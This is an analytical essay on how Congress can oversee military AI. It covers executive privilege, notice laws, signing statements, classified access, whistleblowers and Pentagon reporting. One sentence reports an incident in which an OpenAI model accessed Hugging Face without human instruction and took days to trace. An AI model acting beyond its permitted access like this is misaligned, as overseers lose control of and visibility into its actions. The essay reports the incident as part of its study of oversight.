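*Historical Gloss and Congressional Power* (2013) quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in *Youngstown* that a long executive practice can help define the President's powers if Congress knew of it and never questioned it. Presidents have claimed for decades that they may withhold secrets from Congress. Meanwhile, Congress has kept passing reporting laws and the executive has commonly complied, so neither branch can point to an unbroken practice in its favour.

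The executive has acted on its theory in at least one recent case. Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States told other countries that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. When Trump signed the law, the 2020 NDAA, he wrote that such clauses applied only where advance notice was "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional authority. In May 2020 his administration announced the withdrawal without waiting the 120 days. It relied on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The committees received a notification but lost time they could have used to respond, and the withdrawal became final two months before the next inauguration.

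### The 1986 opinion on "timely" notice

The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier defended President Reagan's silence about the arms sales to Iran in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). Its head, Charles Cooper, was interpreting the 1980 covert action law, which required notice "in a timely fashion". He claimed that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are central to the President's powers. He argued that a statute infringing those powers would be void, so lawyers should resolve any ambiguity in the President's favour. Because "timely" is vague, he concluded, the President had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice and could wait until disclosure no longer threatened the operation's success.

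Cooper acknowledged in a footnote that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not tried to cover both sides. The law's sponsor, Senator Walter Huddleston, had told the Senate in 1980 that the constitutional authority a President could rely on to withhold prior notice did not allow him to withhold timely notice. Cooper answered that the statements of individual members could not settle the dispute. He also relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. But the President in that case was acting with Congress's permission, and the *Zivotofsky* majority later declined to read the Court's precedents so broadly.

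The opinion would be a particular problem for AI oversight because a targeting system, unlike an arms shipment, may run for years. If notice could wait until disclosure no longer threatened success, a President might never have to report a system that was still in use. A law can avoid this by setting a deadline in days. Congress had also used a stricter phrase, "fully and currently informed", elsewhere in the same statute, and a Senate committee had explained that it meant notice without delay.

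The next administration considered a narrower position. *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989) describes a draft letter by William Barr, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Barr proposed to explain that the 1986 opinion covered extraordinary circumstances, such as risks to human life, and only for as long as they lasted.

Two months later, though, the Office of Legal Counsel (1989) opposed a bill that would have barred spending from a reserve fund on covert actions without prior notice to Congress, calling this an unconstitutional condition. Cooper had made the underlying argument in 1986: just as the government cannot make employees give up constitutional rights in return for a job, Congress cannot make a President give up constitutional powers in return for money. The comparison is imperfect, because a President has no right to money that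 Congress has not appropriated. The argument would be stronger against an extreme condition, such as a refusal to pay for the Army unless a committee chose its targets. Requiring the Pentagon to report a tool's error rate before buying more copies takes no command decision away from anyone.

### Signing statements

Presidents often announce such objections in signing statements, written comments that they issue when they sign a bill. These statements do not change the law, but Presidents use them to tell officials how they want it applied. The Open Skies case shows that the wording can help predict what officials will do.

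Each of the last three defence acts drew objections to reporting clauses. Biden (2023), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 2670*, named six clauses in the 2024 act that could require disclosure of highly sensitive secrets or confidential discussions. A year later, Biden (2024), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009*, named twelve. He said that committees had "legitimate needs" for information, and that the executive commonly met them through negotiation while protecting the most sensitive material. He would presume that Congress had written this understanding into the law.

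Trump was blunter about the 2026 act. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) lists 25 provisions that "purport" to require privileged information, and Trump wrote that he would treat them consistently with his authority to withhold it. He also listed five provisions, one of them among the 25, that require a certification, notice or report before certain military or diplomatic actions. He repeated the Open Skies formula almost word for word to limit these five to cases where advance notice is "feasible". The acts differ in length and content, so the rising count does not prove that Presidents have become more secretive. The change in tone is clearer, since Trump did not mention negotiation or the committees' needs.

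None of the three statements mentions the main AI reporting clauses, which are section 251 of the 2024 act (changes to Directive 3000.09), section 1066 of the 2025 act (autonomous weapons), and sections 1061, 1533 and 1535 of the 2026 act (waivers, model assessments and advanced AI). But both Presidents introduced their lists with the word "including", so leaving a clause out was not a promise to comply with it.

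One of Trump's objections could easily extend to AI. He singled out section 1622, which he described as requiring sensitive information on programmes and operations that "become compromised or fail". A law requiring a report whenever a targeting model contributed to a mistaken strike would cover much the same kind of information.

### Why courts rarely settle the matter

The leading case on national security information ended in a compromise. In 1976 a House subcommittee was investigating warrantless government wiretaps. The FBI had used telephone lines leased from AT&T, so the subcommittee subpoenaed the company for the FBI's letters requesting the lines. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The appeals court first told the two sides to negotiate. They nearly agreed that the subcommittee would see edited memoranda about the wiretaps, but they could not agree on how its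 staff would check the editing.

When the case returned, Judge Leventhal (1977) rejected both sides' claims to absolute authority. The subcommittee had argued that courts could not interfere with its subpoena, and the executive had argued that the Constitution gave it complete discretion over national security. Leventhal answered the executive that Congress had powers "equally inseparable from the national security", such as declaring war and raising armies. In his view, the framers had left some boundaries unclear because they expected the branches to compromise.

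He therefore left the constitutional question open and ordered a procedure in which subcommittee staff would choose ten original memoranda at random and compare them with the edited versions. The executive could substitute another memorandum only after satisfying a judge in private. If the check revealed "cheating or deceptiveness", the court would reconsider what the subcommittee needed.

The subcommittee's chance of catching misleading edits depended heavily on the sample size. The executive had offered ten of the 217 memoranda, and the subcommittee wanted a quarter of them, or about 54. If 11 of the 217 had been misleadingly edited, a random sample of ten would have had about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, while a sample of 54 would have had a 96 per cent chance. The same method would suit military AI. The Pentagon could send Congress edited records of AI-assisted strikes,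 and cleared staff could compare a random sample with the originals, provided the sample was large enough to be likely to catch misleading edits.

The two sides eventually settled, so the court never decided whose need was greater. Later disputes over ordinary executive documents and witnesses took years even when Congress won, and a military AI model could become obsolete in that time. The committee in the Fast and Furious case sued in August 2012 and did not get a ruling on the main privilege claim until January 2016. The House Judiciary Committee won court orders in 2008 and 2019 for two former White House lawyers to testify, but appeals delayed the interviews until about two years after the original deadlines, and neither was public.

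Congress may also struggle to get a court to hear its case. Judge Rogers (2020), writing for the full appeals court in Washington, held that a House committee has standing, the right to bring a case, to enforce its subpoena. That removed one common defence but not others, such as the argument that no law authorises the suit. In 2002 a court dismissed a suit by the head of the GAO for executive branch information because he lacked standing. If the Pentagon failed to send a waiver notice, a committee would probably have to subpoena it before suing. Prosecution is no easier, because the Justice Department has long refused to charge officials with contempt of Congress when they withhold information over which the President has claimed privilege.

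Negotiation therefore settles most disputes, and it depends on both branches wanting a deal. President Reagan told agencies in 1982 to comply with Congress as fully as they could and to claim privilege only in "the most compelling circumstances", with his specific approval. Kate Shaw, a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the practices that guided both branches for decades have "largely collapsed". A precise reporting law gives a committee a starting point for negotiating what it should receive and when, though it cannot restore those practices.

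### Which AI duties are safest?

An AI reporting law carries more constitutional risk the closer it comes to secrets, advice to the President or military command. The table ranks five possible reporting duties from the safest to the most open to challenge.

| Duty | Example | Executive's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Yearly totals of targets that a tool nominated, reviewers rejected and investigators later found wrong | Totals could reveal what the tool can do |
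| Notice after the fact | A notice within 48 hours of a strike that killed civilians after AI ranked the target | Details could expose sources or a continuing operation |
| Notice of policy changes | The new text of a directive, with reasons | Some policies and the advice behind them are privileged |
| Advance notice of operations | A notice 15 days before a cyber tool attacks a network | Delay interferes with command |
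| Committee approval | A committee vote before a tool's first use | Congress can bind the executive only by passing a law |

Statistics are the safest thing for Congress to require because they summarize many decisions and need not reveal any one operation or anyone's advice. The attorney general already reports surveillance figures to Congress twice a year. If the totals are sensitive, the Pentagon can put them in a classified annex.

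Congress has long required notice after the fact, as in the War Powers Resolution and the 48-hour rules for sensitive operations. Such notice cannot delay a strike, because it comes afterward. Trump's objection to section 1622 shows that a report on a failure can still provoke a dispute. Congress could reduce the risk of a dispute by requiring the basic facts at once and allowing more time for details that would endanger people in the field.

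The risk of a policy notice depends on who wrote the policy. Directive 3000.09 is a published Pentagon document, and its final text and the reasons for changing it are not deliberations. A demand for a classified presidential memorandum is much easier to contest, as the House Armed Services Committee found when it asked for the 2018 memorandum on cyber operations. A law that requires a description of the new rules is safer than one that requires the memorandum itself, though the committees then have to trust the description.

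Presidents object most consistently to advance notice, but notice of a deployment differs in an important way from notice of an operation. The notice of first deployment in Gillibrand's bill resembles a rule about equipment, which Congress regularly makes. Requiring notice 15 days before a particular attack would limit when a commander could strike. An exception for emergencies, with a written explanation within 48 hours, would address much of the objection to either rule.

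A binding committee veto is unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa. The House overturned their decision under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Supreme Court struck down that power because Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A committee has even less authority than a chamber, so it cannot hold such a veto either. Congress accepted the same point for intelligence in 1980, when it wrote into the covert action law that the committees had to be informed but did not have to give their approval.

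O'Keefe's proposal avoids this problem because Congress would authorise each major deployment by ordinary law. The objection about command could still apply if Congress used the proposal to control weapons in a war. An agency may choose to wait for a committee's agreement because it wants the committee's support for next year's budget, but the committee's refusal would have no legal force.

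## How does classification limit who in Congress can know?

The executive can meet every reporting requirement and still leave most of Congress uninformed, because few people are allowed to read a classified report. Members of Congress need no security clearance, since their office makes them eligible to see classified information, but they have no automatic right to a particular document. The executive applies its "need to know" test to them, as it does to officials. Until September 2021, the Pentagon also required members to answer five screening questions before it admitted them to a special access programme, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021).

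Congressional staff need clearances, and Congress limits how many aides can hold them. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that each representative may have two cleared personal aides, and each senator may have two, or three if the senator sits on a committee such as Armed Services. Committee chairs decide which committee jobs require a clearance. House staff cannot get an interim clearance, so a newly hired AI specialist has to wait for a full one.

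### One targeting tool at four levels of secrecy

Suppose the Pentagon buys a model that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images and ranks them for attack. The table shows who in Congress could read about it under four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Members | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified | Armed services committee members, and others who ask and need to know | Cleared committee staff and some cleared personal aides |
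| Intelligence compartment | Intelligence committee members, and others whom the committee admits | Committee staff with access to the compartment; no House personal aides |
| Special access programme | Defense committee members, and others whom the Pentagon approves | Selected committee staff and one aide to each of the four party leaders |
| Waived special access programme | Chairs and ranking members | Staff directors and a security manager |

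If the tool were an ordinary secret, a member of the House Armed Services Committee could discuss it with a personal aide. The committee's rules let each member designate one aide with a top secret clearance, plus an alternate.

An intelligence compartment adds controls to protect sources and methods, such as the satellite that took the images. Representatives' personal aides may not have access to compartmented information. If the House Intelligence Committee held the report, its chair would consult the ranking member before giving a representative from outside the committee access to it. They could show that representative the whole report, offer a briefing instead, or refuse access. The committee also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it may limit access at the executive's request.

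The Pentagon controls access to its special access programmes more directly. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), members of the defense committees may see the programmes in their committee's jurisdiction, and the intelligence committees may see only those the Pentagon designates as intelligence-related. Personal aides may not see any, whatever clearance they hold. If a member from another committee asked about the launcher tool and a defense committee's chair or ranking member objected, the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary would decide.

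The Secretary of Defense can exempt a programme from the normal reports to Congress. The existence of such a "waived" programme is secret, and the Pentagon gives its budget justification only to the defense committees' staff directors. Most members of those committees could therefore vote on funding for an AI tool in a waived programme without knowing that the tool existed.

Under the law behind these reports, section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Special access programs*), the Pentagon may not start a special access programme until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees. The AI reporting laws have no such requirement. The Pentagon must also justify each new programme's status and identify similar programmes that already exist. But its yearly report covers mainly descriptions, milestones and costs, so a committee could learn what the launcher tool would cost for years ahead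 without learning how often it was wrong.

The Secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but must give it to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee and justify the waiver. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such members, but the law lists the two defense appropriations subcommittees separately, which could bring the total to 12. The waiver clause does not mention the 30-day rule, so the Pentagon should still have to give notice before starting a waived programme, though the law leaves unclear how much the notice must reveal. Unlike a restricted covert action notice, a waiver does not come up for review after 180 days.

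In 2022 Congress extended oversight to secret programmes that earlier laws did not cover, including any that a President sets up outside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* forbids spending on such a programme until the agency has briefed the four party leaders of the House and Senate, but it does not require the agency to tell any committee.

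### The surveillance programme of 2001

Congress has already had to oversee a highly technical secret programme through a handful of leaders. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders, if it believed al-Qaeda was involved. On 25 October the agency's director, Michael Hayden, and White House officials briefed the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. Officials gave 17 briefings to members and staff before the press exposed the programme in December 2005. The full committees did not hear about it officially until May 2006. By then 31 members had attended a briefing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

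Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney on 17 July 2003. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney replied, according to an extract from his book published by the digital rights group EFF.

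Rockefeller released the letter after the programme became public. Shrader reported in *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* that Bush and his advisers were suggesting Congress had vetted the programme, while some Democrats said they had never approved it. Hayden later said that no member he briefed had suggested stopping it. Members who doubted a programme but could not investigate their doubts might well have stayed quiet, so a member's silence is weak evidence of approval.

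Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was less sympathetic, telling The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. Rockefeller may also have had longer to act than he suggested. His staff told UPI (2005) that his first briefing was on the day he wrote the letter, but Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, described a January 2003 briefing that Rockefeller also attended, according to emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008). Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have pressed harder, but doing so would not have given him an engineer or a lawyer to tell him whether his worries were justified.

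The leaders also depended on the White House to tell them about disagreements within the executive branch. In March 2004 senior Justice Department lawyers concluded that parts of the programme lacked legal support. White House officials called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting but invited nobody from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, who all attended, denied that the leaders had agreed to this.

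It is unclear whether such narrow briefings were lawful. In January 2006, Cumming, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, compared them with the notification laws. Their legality depended partly on whether the programme counted as covert action, since the Gang of Eight procedure applies only to covert action.

### Why isolation matters more for AI

A senator with long experience of foreign policy can form a view on arming a rebel group after an hour's briefing. But the same senator might be satisfied to hear that the launcher tool is 99 per cent accurate, unless a statistician was there to ask about false alarms. Someone who has built image classifiers would also ask whether the test pictures came from the same satellite and season as the pictures the tool is used on.

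If the tool were in a waived programme, none of these specialists could attend without approval from the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. The people in charge of the tool would decide whether Congress could bring someone able to find its faults. The staff directors could attend, but they run a committee's staff and may know no more about machine learning than the members do.

Secrecy caused a similar failure inside the Justice Department. Until May 2003 a single lawyer in its Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the opinions supporting the NSA programme, and even his immediate superior did not know about it. When other lawyers gained access, they had the expertise to compare Yoo's opinions with the facts, and they found that the opinions did not accurately describe some of what the agency was doing.

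### What a member who finds a problem can do

Suppose a ranking member learns that the launcher tool often flags buses by mistake and that the Pentagon will not fix it. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in Congress's official work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. The ranking member could therefore describe the tool's errors in a committee hearing without going to prison, but might be prosecuted for repeating them to a reporter.

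The clause does not stop the House or Senate from censuring or expelling its own members, and both chambers' ethics committees can investigate leaks of intelligence information. The executive could also respond to a leak by telling the member's committee less in future.

Members can use official procedures instead. Either intelligence committee may vote to publish classified information that it holds. The President then has five days to object, and if he does, the full chamber can decide whether to publish. In 2018 the House committee released a Republican memo this way, criticising FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump agreed to the release, so the case does not show what happens when a President objects. The procedure also requires a committee majority, which a ranking member from the minority party does not have.

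A closed session would let the ranking member warn colleagues without telling the public. In the Senate, if one senator moves to close the doors and another seconds the motion, the presiding officer must clear the galleries. Democrats did this in November 2005 to press for an inquiry into intelligence on Iraq. The House has its own procedure for secret sessions. But a speech to the whole chamber about a waived programme would disclose it to far more people than the Pentagon had approved, so a cautious member might prefer to hint at it.

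Public hints about classified programs do not achieve much. In 2011 two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act in a way that would shock Americans, but did not say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

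### Whistleblowers

An engineer who tests the launcher tool may know about its mistakes long before any member of Congress does. A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first take the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first get directions on how to do so securely.

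Presidents have never accepted that this law settles who controls the information. When President Clinton signed it, he wrote that it did not limit his constitutional authority to review and control disclosures of classified information to Congress. In September 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, which an inspector general had found credible. The House Intelligence Committee's chairman subpoenaed him, and the congressional intelligence committees received the complaint later that month. Just Security's *Q&A on Whistleblower Complaint Being Withheld from Congressional Intelligence Committees* examines the dispute.

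A dispute in 2026 shows how an agency can slow the process at several points. In May 2025 a whistleblower accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of restricting access to an intelligence report for political reasons. The Gang of Eight did not see the complaint until 2 February 2026, and it was heavily redacted. When its members asked for the report itself, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, called this unprecedented in a letter (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). They added that the whistleblower had still not been told how to contact the committees securely.

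Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) reports the office's denial. The complaint may also have been weak. PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reports that the inspector general at the time did not find the claim about restricting intelligence credible. The next inspector general, Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, wrote that he would not have treated the complaint as urgent. According to KRDO, he also called the underlying report the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint and said that officials would normally describe it to the Gang of Eight only orally. Without the report, the eight leaders could not check either side's account.

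The engineer would face further obstacles in a special access programme. U.S. Air Force policy requires advance approval for discussing such programmes with Congress. An engineer who broke this rule could lose access, and could not do the job without it. Fear of investigation may also discourage people from using even the lawful route. In September 2026 Representative Jason Crow said that Congress had received no information about defense secretary Pete Hegseth's sweeping leak investigation, which Crow called part of an effort to create fear (CBS News, *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*).

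### Secrets that belong to contractors

Companies, as well as the government, may keep secret some of what Congress needs to know. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that technology companies may misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or resist sharing their data and algorithms with the government. If the Pentagon bought the launcher tool without obtaining its training records, officials could answer a committee's questions honestly and still not know whether the training images included any buses.

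Trade secrecy is a weaker ground for refusing Congress than for refusing the public. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from people who request records, but it expressly gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee could also subpoena the company, although the executive branch might try to stop the company from complying, as it did with AT&T in 1976.

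The simplest solution is to settle access in the contract. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a high-risk model unless the supplier agreed to let government testers examine it and share the results with cleared congressional staff. The company could keep its source code and model weights private, because testers don't need them to measure how often a model mistakes buses for launchers. Some questions would still need the company's engineers, who may lack clearance to learn how the military uses their model. They might not know that it is choosing targets, even though they know its weaknesses best.

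### What an enemy could learn

The executive has good reasons to restrict some of this information. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves special access mainly for information that faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that ordinary protection would not secure. A targeting model's weaknesses could meet that test. If an enemy learned that the model mistakes fuel tankers for launchers at dusk, it could park tankers in the open every evening to make US forces waste missiles on them.

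Facts that look harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, warns that an adversary could work out a secret by piecing together declassified data. For instance, if public reports showed the launcher tool's accuracy falling in the same quarter that the Army sent it to Norway, a reader could guess that it performs badly in snow.

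The risk of briefing more people in Congress about an AI tool depends on how many people already know about it. If 2,000 officials and contractor employees work on the tool, briefing 20 more congressional staff increases the number by 1 per cent. If only 50 people know, the same 20 staff increase it by 40 per cent, and the executive has a much better case for keeping them out. Whenever the Pentagon waives the normal reports, it could tell the committee leaders how many people already know.

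Officials also classify information that does not need to be secret. In October 2026, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Pentagon's procedures cause "incorrect classifications" and trap vital data, Lawrence reported. An Air Force notice had described frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg ordered a trial of an AI system to help manage classification. The system could speed up reviews, but Wallin points out that it could also make mistakes faster than people do.

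### Ways to let more people read

Congress already uses the easiest remedy, an unclassified report with a classified annex, for waivers of Directive 3000.09 and for autonomous weapons. Voters can read the unclassified part if the committee or the Pentagon publishes it. But officials can put almost everything in the annex. Congress could prevent this by listing what the unclassified part must contain. For high-risk AI, those contents might be the number of tools in use, how many the government has tested independently and how many incidents it has reported. Error rates and the conditions in which each tool fails would stay in the annex.

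Declassification review would suit legal reasoning better than test results. Patel suggests requiring it for important surveillance court opinions on AI, as Congress already does for that court's other major opinions. Reviewers can often explain what a court allowed while hiding the target and the method. The same approach could work for the legal review of a targeting tool, but redacting a list of the tool's weaknesses would probably leave little useful information. Patel also expects preparing disclosures to strengthen the agencies' internal overseers, because officials would almost certainly have to involve them.

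Patel proposed public summaries of the annual AI inventories that NSM-25 required before President Trump revoked it. Congress could require the inventories by law instead. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already publish information about some of their AI systems, so summaries are practical for at least part of the government. The public would learn from a summary what kinds of AI an agency uses, though not how well they work, and agencies would have to omit programmes whose existence is secret.

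Neither these measures nor simply clearing more personal aides would help a committee leader who needs expert advice on a waived programme. POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) reproduces an amendment that Senator Chris Murphy proposed in 2019 but withdrew, which would have given every senator on a committee overseeing secret programmes one personal aide cleared for top secret compartments. This would have helped with intelligence compartments, but the Pentagon's current rules would still keep those aides out of every special access programme.

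A more useful change would be to let each defense committee name technical specialists who could see all the AI programmes in its jurisdiction, including waived ones. The executive branch would probably object, citing the President's control over access to secrets, but one specialist for each party on each of the six panels listed in section 119 would add only 12 people.

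## Would Congress use the reports it received?

Specialists with full access could explain a report on a targeting model to members of Congress, but sceptics doubt that enough members would want to know. Few voters ask about secret software, members of the President's party may not want to embarrass the Pentagon, and both parties are eager to stay ahead of China. Reports may also arrive late or go unread.

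### Weak incentives

Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence oversight, blames part of the problem on a lack of interest among voters and interest groups, and on rules that Congress made for itself. House rules generally let a member sit on the intelligence committee for only four of any six consecutive two-year terms, so members often leave soon after learning the subject.

The armed services committees have stronger reasons to pay attention, because bases and defence contractors employ many of their members' constituents. But those jobs give members more reason to ask where a system will be built than how often it misidentifies civilian vehicles as military ones.

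Members of Congress do not always read even the most important secret documents. In October 2002, before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, the intelligence agencies sent it a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The full text recorded some agencies' dissents, but by most accounts only a handful of senators read past the summary. Members could likewise miss an AI system's error rate for cities if it appeared on page 60 of a report and not in the summary.

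Party loyalty can also determine how members interpret the evidence. On 2 September 2025 US forces struck a boat they suspected of carrying drugs, then killed two survivors in a second strike. Some senators watched the footage in a classified briefing that December. According to Deseret News (2025), some Republicans argued afterwards that the strike was justified, while Democrats said the footage contradicted the White House's account.

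Competition with China affects which questions members ask. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy*, a March 2026 release from Senator Jim Banks's office, contains his letter to Hegseth about the AI Futures Steering Committee. Banks suggested six subjects for the committee to study, all concerning China. They include how far Chinese models lag behind American ones and how the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. None covers how the Pentagon would test its own systems or keep people in charge of decisions, which the law also requires the committee to plan for.

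Interest in China can still lead a member to look at American models. In August Senator Jim Banks asked Treasury secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of models that companies have not released. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from Banks's office, cites an incident in which an OpenAI model accessed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without human instruction. It took several days to identify the model as responsible.

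Some critics think Congress has stopped doing its job on intelligence altogether. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, a Bulwark opinion piece by someone who helped write the 2004 intelligence reform law, calls Congress "AWOL". One of its examples is the section 702 surveillance programme, which members let expire on 14 June 2026 because they could not agree on an extension.

The sceptics are probably right that most members would not read most AI reports, but a report can be useful long after it arrives. Senate staff learned what the CIA had done in its interrogations from cables that were several years old. If a strike killed a busload of people in 2029, investigators could use three years of quarterly error rates to see whether officials had known about the problem. Officials would also have to write each report knowing that a member might read it.

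### Late reports and reports written by AI

The Pentagon owed Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures in Fortune (2026). The 2020 total works out to between five and six reports per working day.

The Pentagon's legislative staff typically go through each new defence law "almost line by line" to find its reporting requirements, Elizabeth Field, a former GAO official, said in a 2023 interview. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports GAO's finding that identifying these requirements and assigning them to the right teams could take three to six months.

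The Pentagon can take up to six months to assign a report to a team, which is too long for some AI deadlines. President Trump signed the 2026 defence act on 18 December 2025, and the Pentagon's update on security rules for AI contractors was due 180 days later, on 16 June. If assigning the update took the full six months, the team would have received the job at about the time it was due. Basumallik and colleagues warned that Congress might have to be "dogged" in following up on this update. They doubted that the Pentagon would weigh security risks seriously when its strategy put speed first.

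The Pentagon is using AI to write reports that Congress requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he could load the relevant papers into a model and have it draft an annual report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune. Another official told a short-staffed team to do its best with the Pentagon's AI platform. A week later, the team called the result the best report it had written in five years. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* notes that the official did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot check the team's opinion.

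AI drafting makes it harder to argue that reports cost too much. It may do little harm in an inventory or a table of monthly totals if someone checks the figures against the logs. It is a bigger problem when Congress asks officials to justify a decision. An official who asks a model to defend a decision already made skips the work that, in Deeks's view, makes written reasons useful, and the model will almost always produce a plausible defense. Congress could require the official who accepted a tool's risks to sign the justification personally and answer questions about it.

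### What members asked about AI in 2026

Officials have confirmed some military uses of AI that worried members, including Grok's contribution to the Maven Smart System during the Iran war, which they confirmed in the sworn declaration in June. The press has only speculated about whether AI helped select the girls' school that US forces struck in Minab.

The information about Grok came from a sworn declaration, not a public reply to Congress. In a letter of 9 February published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), the signatories told Hegseth they were concerned about his plan to put Grok on the Pentagon's network, citing its antisemitic posts and the fake pornography it had reportedly produced. The declaration came four months later.

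Letters on other subjects have had no more visible success. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a July letter about the Pentagon's agreements to put eight companies' technology on its classified networks. Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the Steering Committee by early May. On 14 May, Banks (2026) wrote to the administration again about Anthropic's Mythos model and requested another briefing within 60 days.

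| Subject | Who asked | What has become public |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on the Pentagon's network | Ossoff and other signatories, February | No reply, but a June declaration confirmed one wartime use |
| Plans for the AI Futures Steering Committee | Banks, March | No reply |
| The update to Directive 3000.09 | Gallego, June | No reply |
| Eight companies' AI on classified networks | Warren, July | No reply |
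| The strike on the school in Minab | Senators, through the June defence bill | Congress still lacked the investigation in mid-June |
| Progress on the Pentagon's responsible AI plan | Senate Armed Services Committee, through GAO | A detailed report in October |

Some of these members may have received private answers, particularly Banks, who asked for staff briefings. But the only full public answer in the table came from GAO, which has auditors to pursue a question and a legal right to many agency records.

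### GAO's review of responsible AI

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". In 2024 the Senate committee asked GAO to examine how well the department was carrying it out. GAO explained in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, that the chief digital and AI office writes the guidance while the armed services and defence agencies put it into practice. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Since August 2025 it has been under Michael, whose job includes getting new technology to the military quickly.

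Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, also reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

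According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting other services' practices while setting up its own rules. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

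GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI system each. Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. An Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. GAO cautions that these answers do not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI.

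If nobody monitors a model's output, the Pentagon cannot tell Congress how often the model is wrong. Hegseth also cut civilian posts in the department's independent weapons testing office from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, in a reorganisation meant to remove what he called redundant work. GAO found that this left fewer people to look for flaws in weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A law that required test results without funding testers might produce reports with little in them.

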